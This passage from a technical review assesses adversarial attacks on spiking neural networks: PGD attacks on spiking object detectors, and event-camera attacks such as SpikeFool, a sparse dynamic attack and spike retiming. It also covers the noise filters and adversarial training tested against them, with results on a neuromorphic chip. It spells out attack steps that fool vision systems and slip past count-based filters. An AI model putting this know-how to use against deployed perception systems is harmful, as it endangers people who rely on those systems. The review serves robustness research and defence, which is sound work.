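Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, argue that robustness can depend on a network's computational substrate, meaning the kind of arithmetic it performs. They study object detection, where a network draws a labelled box around each object in a picture. They report that one spiking detector fails in a way that is harder to notice, not that spiking detectors are harder to fool.

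They attacked four spiking detectors, and the conventional detectors these were derived from, on the first 1,000 validation images of the COCO dataset. The attack used ten steps of PGD, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, and aimed to lower the network's total confidence in its detections. This normally makes a conventional detector's boxes disappear. Accuracy is measured as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places.

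| Detector | Attack | Detections lost | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny, non-spiking | PGD, 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| SpikeYOLO, spiking | PGD, 8/255 | 85.6% | 91.1% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | PGD, 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | PGD, 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | PGD, 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| EMS-YOLO, spiking | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

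At 8/255, EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its detections while its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. Nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong. A safety monitor that only counts detections would have missed the attack, so this failure is a practical danger even if a better attack behaves differently. The other three spiking detectors mostly lost their detections, as conventional detectors do.

It is less clear why the attack, which was meant to remove detections, removed far fewer with a budget of 8/255 than with 2/255, since the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. A simple explanation is that ten large steps optimised the attack's objective poorly on this network. With 100 steps of Auto-PGD, the share of detections removed rose to 89%, and the unusual pattern almost disappeared.

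Kang and Baek reject gradient masking as the cause. They point out that transferred images had little effect, that more steps removed more detections, and that an attack aimed at the membrane potentials affected only EMS-YOLO. Weak transfer is poor evidence, as the SVHN results above show. The membrane attack increased the loss of mAP by just 2.4 percentage points, or about 0.013 mAP, while clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs. The effect of extra steps does suggest that the gradients contain useful information, but also that the ten-step attack failed to use it.

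Of the four detectors, only EMS-YOLO meets Kang and Baek's three requirements for efficient spiking hardware: binary spikes, addition without multiplication, and no large matrix products. They acknowledge that a single example can't show whether meeting these requirements causes the failure.

### The best non-spiking defences

The highest accuracy under attack among the converted networks also came from stronger training before conversion. Schmolli and colleagues trained the non-spiking source with a budget of 8/255, and the resulting sparse spiking VGG-16 had 83.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept 40.0% under ten steps of the PGD ensemble at that budget. Özdenizci and Legenstein trained a non-spiking VGG-11 with the same budget. It had 85.1% clean accuracy and kept 53.6% under ten steps of PGD and 45.1% under AutoAttack, but the spiking network converted from it kept only 26.9% under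 20 steps of the ensemble.

The VGG-11 is a modest baseline. On RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack, the leading non-spiking networks had passed 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2024, with about 93% clean accuracy. They were far larger and had trained on tens of millions of generated images or more, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to spiking. But the diffusion-aided spiking network that Xu and colleagues attacked had also trained on millions of generated images, and its robust accuracy was only about 29%.

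Training is part of the difficulty. Özdenizci and Legenstein found that fine-tuning a spiking network on adversarial images became unstable at budgets above 2/255, and even their non-spiking VGG-11 needed a budget of 8/255 to reach 45%.

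## Event-camera data and attacks on spike timing

Most of the networks tested so far classified still images, but engineers build spiking hardware largely for event cameras. Because these cameras report only changes in brightness, a motionless scene produces almost no data. Each event consists of the pixel's position (x, y), the polarity of the change (p, brighter or darker) and the time (t), with microsecond resolution.

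### Why a brightness budget does not fit

Before training a network, researchers usually divide a recording into time bins and count the events for each pixel and polarity in each bin. An integer grid keeps the counts, while a binary grid records only whether any event occurred. With 128 by 128 pixels, two polarities and ten bins, a recording becomes 327,680 values.

A perturbation budget of 8/255 makes little sense for event-camera data. On a binary grid, the smallest possible change is from 0 to 1, about 32 times that budget, and no camera could output 0.03 of an event. A budget of 1 would let an attacker rewrite the whole recording. Realistic attackers add, delete or move whole events, so the size of an attack is the number of events it changes or how far it moves them in time.

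Three datasets recur in this work. N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS are event recordings of still images, which produce events only because the image or the camera moves. DVS Gesture shows people making 11 kinds of gesture, some of which differ only in the order of their movements, such as clockwise and anticlockwise arm circles.

### DVS-Attacks and two noise filters

Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021), in *DVS-Attacks*, proposed five attacks on event data. They tested them on two small spiking networks, with 92.0% clean accuracy on DVS Gesture and 95% on N-MNIST. Four of the attacks left these accuracies:

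| Attack | What it changes | DVS Gesture | N-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | values in selected frames, chosen by gradient | 15.2% | 4% |
| Frame | adds events at every border pixel, at every timestep | 9.9% | 8% |
| Corner | adds events in a corner, over a growing area | 0% | 0% |
| Dash | adds events at two neighbouring pixels, at every timestep | 0% | 0% |

Only the sparse attack uses gradients. The corner attack keeps growing until the network makes a mistake, so the 0% accuracy it produces shows little about robustness without a limit on the attack's size. The frame attack is also large. It can add as many as 1,016 events per timestep across the 508 border pixels of a 128-by-128 recording.

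The team then added two filters for removing camera noise. The background activity filter deletes an event if no neighbouring pixel was active shortly before. It restored accuracy to more than 90% under the sparse attack but to at most 28.4% under the dash attack on DVS Gesture. The mask filter deletes all events from any pixel whose total exceeds a limit. It worked well against all four attacks when the limit was high, because the attacked pixels fired far more often than the rest.

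The fifth attack avoids the mask filter by moving to new pixels after a fixed number of frames. When the filter's limit was higher than that number, accuracy fell below 23.5% on DVS Gesture and below 2% on N-MNIST. With a stricter limit of 25 events, accuracy on DVS Gesture was 71.2% when the attack stayed on each pixel for 50 frames. In a preliminary test by Marchisio and colleagues, the same filter setting lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on unaltered recordings. The filter had therefore stopped the attack almost completely, and nearly all of the 20.8-point loss that they attribute to the attack came from the filter deleting useful events.

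### SpikeFool and the number of changed events

*DVS-Attacks* does not report how many events its attacks change. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, reimplemented the sparse attack and found that it typically changed tens or hundreds of thousands of values. Their own attack, SpikeFool, adapts an image attack called SparseFool:

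1. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current input and calculates the shortest step that reaches it.
2. It concentrates the change in as few values as possible.
3. It rounds every value to 0 or 1, runs the network, and repeats the process if the answer is still correct.

Near the decision boundary, the attack's calculated step becomes so small that it may not push any neuron past its threshold, so Büchel and colleagues set a minimum step size. Without this minimum, the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings, which made the network look robust. With it, the success rate was at least 99.5%.

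| Attack | N-MNIST, success | N-MNIST, median changes | DVS Gesture, success | DVS Gesture, median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeFool | 99.5% | 256 | 99.9% | 200 |
| Spike-compatible gradient (2020) | 100% | 865 | 99.8% | 1,346 |
| Sparse attack from *DVS-Attacks* | 74.4% | 32,300 | 92.4% | 227,343 |

When attacks succeed nearly every time, the number of changes they make to the input is a better measure of robustness than the success rate. Adversarial training with a version of TRADES lowered SpikeFool's success rate on DVS Gesture recordings only from 98.2% to 97.7%, but raised the median number of changes from 438 to 1,434. Clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3%. The training probably made the network harder to fool, although SpikeFool does not always find the smallest change and may simply have searched less efficiently.

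### An attack without the training surrogate

Lun and colleagues have in mind an attacker who obtains a neuromorphic device and knows the weights, the architecture and the neuron equations, but not the training surrogate. Their own surrogate, PDSG, needs only the spread of the membrane potentials, which the attacker can measure by running the network. They derive it in three steps:

1. Shift a neuron's potential V up and down by zσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the potentials in the neuron's channel and z is a random number from a standard bell curve.
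2. If the threshold θ lies between the two shifted potentials, the neuron fires in one case but not the other, and the estimated slope is |z|/(2σ). Otherwise, the slope is zero.
3. Average the slope over all values of z.

The result, before the small shift mentioned earlier, is a bell curve centred on the threshold:

g(V) = exp(−(V − θ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

One step of the derivation assumes that the neuron's potential is near its channel's average, so the curve suits unusual neurons less well.

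For binary recordings, the team combined this surrogate with a sparse dynamic attack. Each binary value can change in only one direction, so the attack first discards those whose change would help the network. It picks the 10 most promising of the rest in the first iteration, 20 in the second and so on. It then runs the network with each value flipped on its own and keeps only the flips that help the attack, so a poor surrogate can suggest bad candidates but can't make the attack keep a useless flip. Once the network misclassifies the recording, a binary search undoes as many of the least useful flips as possible.

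These are the results on a spiking ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10-DVS:

| Timesteps | Clean accuracy | Success, under 200 changes | Success, under 800 changes | Success, no limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.5% | 77% | 100% | 100% | 87 |
| 10 | 78.2% | 38% | 82% | 100% | 303 |
| 20 | 82.4% | 5% | 13% | 89% | 2,570 |

Lun and colleagues report that a limit of 800 changes amounts to 0.24% of a recording with ten timesteps. SpikeFool succeeded on 70% of recordings within that limit and needed a median of 491 changes.

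Going from 10 to 20 timesteps doubles the number of values, but the median number of changes rose more than eightfold. The networks with more timesteps may be more robust, but the search also worked less well on them. An attacker with no limit on changes could turn any recording into one of another class, so a successful attack existed in the 11% of cases where the search failed at 20 timesteps. The results also depend on the attack's settings. Testing only ten candidates per iteration reduced the success rate at 10 timesteps from 100% to 12%.

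The same experiments contain some of the best evidence that leak can improve robustness. As the leak increased from none (λ = 1) to strong (λ = 0.25), the median number of changes the attack made rose from 106 to 402, and the median for SpikeFool rose from 253 to 897. Lun and colleagues found no such benefit on still CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 2/255, where PGD with their surrogate succeeded 68% to 70% of the time at every leak setting. This difference fits the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which leaky neurons filter out only brief disturbances, because a flipped event lasts one timestep. More leak may also make the attack's search less efficient, so some of the extra changes may not reflect robustness.

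### Moving spikes without adding or deleting any

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to changing when existing spikes occur. Each spike must keep its pixel and polarity and stay within the recording, and no two spikes from the same pixel and polarity may share a time bin. On a grid of integer event counts, a bin's whole count moves as one unit. The number of events at every pixel therefore stays the same, so a filter that only counts events per pixel, such as the mask filter, can't detect the attack.

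If δ is the number of bins by which a spike moves, the attacker has one of three budgets:

- largest shift: |δ| ≤ ε for every spike
- total shift: Σ|δ| ≤ ε
- spikes moved: the number of spikes with δ ≠ 0 is at most ε

Moving one spike by three bins and another by one costs 3, 4 and 2 under these budgets.

A move is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative. The attack handles this much as a surrogate gradient handles a spike:

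1. It gives every possible move a score and converts each spike's scores into probabilities.
2. It makes a "soft" recording by spreading each spike over its possible bins. A spike with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for bins 4, 5 and 6 puts those fractions in the three bins.
3. It makes a valid recording by going through the moves from most to least probable, and accepting each one if the target bin is free and some budget is left.
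4. It runs the network on the valid recording but sends the gradient back through the soft one.
5. It adjusts the scores by the sign of the gradient and repeats, for 20 iterations with the first budget and 40 with the others.

The scores increase

objective = classification error − 20 · crowding − 10 · overspending

where crowding measures how far the soft recording puts more than one spike in a bin, and overspending measures how far it exceeds the budget. Running the network on the valid recording matters. When Yu and colleagues used the soft one instead, success under a total-shift budget of 8,000 fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

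These are the success rates on binary grids with ten time bins, counting only recordings that the network had classified correctly:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Any spike, one bin | 1,000 spikes | 2,000 spikes | 4,000 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DVS Gesture | 95.1% | 98.9% | 27.7% | 67.9% | 98.5% |
| VGG, DVS Gesture | 95.1% | 96.4% | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
| Transformer, DVS Gesture | 91.7% | 92.1% | 43.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% |
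| ResNet-18, CIFAR10-DVS | 78.3% | 100% | 26% | 42% | 80% |
| Transformer, CIFAR10-DVS | 81.3% | 100% | 52% | 92% | 100% |

Moving 4,000 spikes affects 2.5% of the spikes in a DVS Gesture recording and 3.8% in a CIFAR10-DVS recording.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because event cameras have timing errors, but the width of the bins makes this doubtful. An N-MNIST recording lasts 300 milliseconds, so ten equal bins last 30 milliseconds each, and a camera with microsecond resolution would rarely misplace an event by that much. A small timing error could move a spike near the edge of its bin into the next one, but the average distance to the nearer edge is 7.5 milliseconds. The attack is more plausible if someone can alter the data between the camera and the network.

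The paper also compares retiming with attacks that add and delete events, and finds it competitive with the same number of changes. But a moved spike empties one bin and fills another, which an add-and-delete attack would count as two changes. Allowing for this gives a different picture:

| Network and dataset | Retiming, 2,000 moves | Sparse dynamic attack, 4,000 changes | SpikeFool, 4,000 changes |
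|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DVS Gesture | 67.9% | 91.2% | 72.9% |
| VGG, DVS Gesture | 87.2% | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10-DVS | 42% | 100% | 93% |

Any retiming of spikes can also be done by deleting and adding spikes, so the best possible add-and-delete attack succeeds at least as often as the retiming attack in each row. SpikeFool's success rate of 25.5% on the VGG is therefore due to a weak search and isn't evidence that the network is robust.

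### Are integer grids more robust?

Retiming usually worked less well on integer grids. Moving 4,000 units fooled the DVS Gesture VGG 67.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% on the binary grid. Yu and colleagues explain that counts vary more smoothly over time than on-off values, so the same shift disturbs the neurons less.

Their appendix suggests that part of the difference is gradient masking. In one experiment, they optimised retimings jointly against six N-MNIST networks, three spiking and three non-spiking. With 300 moves on the integer grid, the joint attack fooled the spiking VGG 97.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the attack on that network alone. When any spike could move by one bin, the rates were 99.8% and 46.3%. Both attacks had the same budget, so the attack on the spiking VGG alone could have made the same moves but failed to find them.

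The three non-spiking networks were also vulnerable to retiming. On the binary grid, with a total shift of 500 bins, the joint attack fooled them 93% to 97% of the time, compared with 28% to 51% for the spiking networks. This is weak evidence for spiking robustness because the attack had exact gradients only for the non-spiking networks. With all three budgets enforced at once, the attack fooled the spiking ResNet and VGG more often than their non-spiking counterparts.

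### Training and filtering against retiming

Yu and colleagues used their own attack to adversarially train the DVS Gesture VGG. On the binary grid, this training reduced clean accuracy to between 23% and 48%, and accuracy under the same attack stayed below 10%. Results were better on the integer grid. In the table, the undefended network's accuracies under attack are derived from its clean accuracy and the attack's success rates.

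| Attack on the integer grid | Undefended | Trained on total shift of 8,000 | Trained on 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 68.8% | 72.2% |
| Total shift of 2,000 | 80.9% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Total shift of 8,000 | 42.7% | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| 1,000 moves | 74.3% | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| 4,000 moves | 30.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |

Training improved accuracy under the larger attacks, but the trained networks had lost so much clean accuracy that they did worse than the undefended network under the smaller ones. The reported gains may also be overstated. The accuracy of the network trained on total shift rose from 40.6% when spikes could move by one bin to 43.4% when they could move by three, a classic sign that the attack missed some adversarial inputs.

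Simple filters did no better. One filter randomly dropped 20% of the events that closely followed another at the same pixel. It cut clean accuracy from 95.1% to 49.0%, and an attack that retimed 4,000 spikes still succeeded 87.2% of the time. Averaging neighbouring pixels in every frame reduced the attack's success rate to 3.0% but cut clean accuracy to 22.9%.

### How a network can ignore spike order and still be vulnerable

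These results seem to contradict the shuffling test by Bu and colleagues, in which randomizing the order of spikes reduced the networks' accuracy only slightly, even on CIFAR10-DVS.

Shuffling moves spikes at random, whereas an attacker chooses where they go. Random moves tend to cancel when a neuron adds up many inputs. For example, suppose a leaky neuron with threshold 1 and λ = 0.5 receives one spike from each of 100 pixels over ten bins, each with weight 0.035. If ten spikes arrive in each bin, the input is 0.35 per bin and the potential levels off at 0.7, so the neuron never fires. Most random orders give the same result. But an attacker who can move each spike by up to one bin can gather the spikes from bins 1 to 3 in bin 2, where the input becomes 30 × 0.035 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. Doing the same in bins 5 and 8 brings the total to three output spikes, although no pixel has gained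 or lost an event.

A network that carries its information in spike counts can still be vulnerable to attacks on spike timing, because the timing of the input helps determine the counts inside the network. Changing the timing may therefore change the count that the next layer receives, even if that layer uses only the number of spikes. Hao and colleagues' counterexample to rate-based attacks works in the same way.

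CIFAR10-DVS recordings show still objects, which a network can recognise without knowing the order of events. Recognising the gestures in DVS Gesture requires some information about order, but the shuffling test did not include that dataset.

### The adaptive attack on CIFAR10-DVS

The adaptive surrogates of Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the robustness of some networks on still images, but had much less effect on event data. Wang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained nine-layer VGGs with eight timesteps on CIFAR10-DVS, using a budget of 8/255. For networks given standard adversarial training, the attack success rate rose from 36.1% with Auto-PGD and the training surrogate to 49.1% with the new attack.

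If these rates cover all recordings, including the 20.3% that the network got wrong before the attack, the older attack caused about 16 points of the errors and the new one about 29. The accuracies under attack were these:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Left by older attack | Left by new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 79.7% | 63.9% | 50.9% |
| Regularised adversarial | 82.5% | 64.8% | 55.4% |
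| Adversarial, with sparsity penalty | 79.4% | 63.7% | 56.4% |
| TRADES | 76.6% | 65.8% | 63.2% |

By comparison, the network with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 kept only 11.6%.

The attack may still be too weak. It caused nearly twice as many errors as the older attack, and this test ran it for only 100 iterations, whereas on CIFAR-10 its success was still rising after 1,000. The backward pass is also longer here, with eight timesteps instead of the four used for still images.

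A perturbation budget poorly suited to the data probably explains more of the difference. If the frames hold event counts, 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by only about a thirtieth of an event. Clean accuracy supports this explanation, because the networks seem to have lost little of it in learning to resist the attack. Adversarial training with this budget usually lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by many points, but these networks reached around 78%, about the same as the undefended CIFAR10-DVS networks of Lun and colleagues and Yu and colleagues.

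The networks may be robust to such tiny changes, especially the one trained with TRADES, against which the new attack gained less than three points, but that would not make them robust to adding or removing whole events. Undefended networks on the same dataset failed on 82% of recordings after fewer than 800 flipped values. Running the sparse dynamic attack on the adversarially trained networks would show whether they also resist changes that a camera could produce.

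### On a physical chip

Of the event-data attacks described here, only those of Büchel and colleagues were tested on a neuromorphic chip. They used the Speck2b, a SynSense prototype with 327,000 spiking neurons and 8-bit weights. It has no timesteps, and each neuron updates whenever an event arrives. Marchisio and colleagues, Lun and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on graphics processors, and Yu and colleagues report only simulations.

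Büchel and colleagues computed SpikeFool attacks in simulation, using 2-millisecond bins, and converted the results back into timed events. They transferred only the added events, because SpikeFool rarely deletes any. On 777 DVS Gesture recordings, the attack succeeded 88.05% of the time on the chip and 93.28% in simulation. The successful attacks added a median of 903 spikes, or 9.3%. They suggest that the chip dropped some events when too many arrived at once, and that the conversion from bins lost some detail. The five-point gap is therefore not evidence of a defence, and an attacker who owned the chip could test several candidate attacks and keep whichever worked.

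They also made adversarial patches, small patterns of events meant to make the network classify any recording as a chosen gesture. Averaged over the 11 target gestures, the patches succeeded 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip, compared with about 20% for random patches. The largest drop between simulation and chip was for the "arm roll" gesture, from 63.6% to 5.0%, because the patch produced more events than the chip could process. A flashing light in front of the camera might have the same effect as a patch, but the team did not test this, because they sent the events to the chip as data.

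Retiming attacks may transfer less easily to a chip such as the Speck2b. Büchel and colleagues found that patches computed with coarser time bins were much less effective on that chip, and the main retiming results use only ten bins per recording. With 40 bins, moving 4,000 spikes fooled the DVS Gesture VGG only 13.3% of the time on the binary grid, down from 98.9%, although finer bins also leave more separate spikes, so 4,000 is a smaller share of the total.
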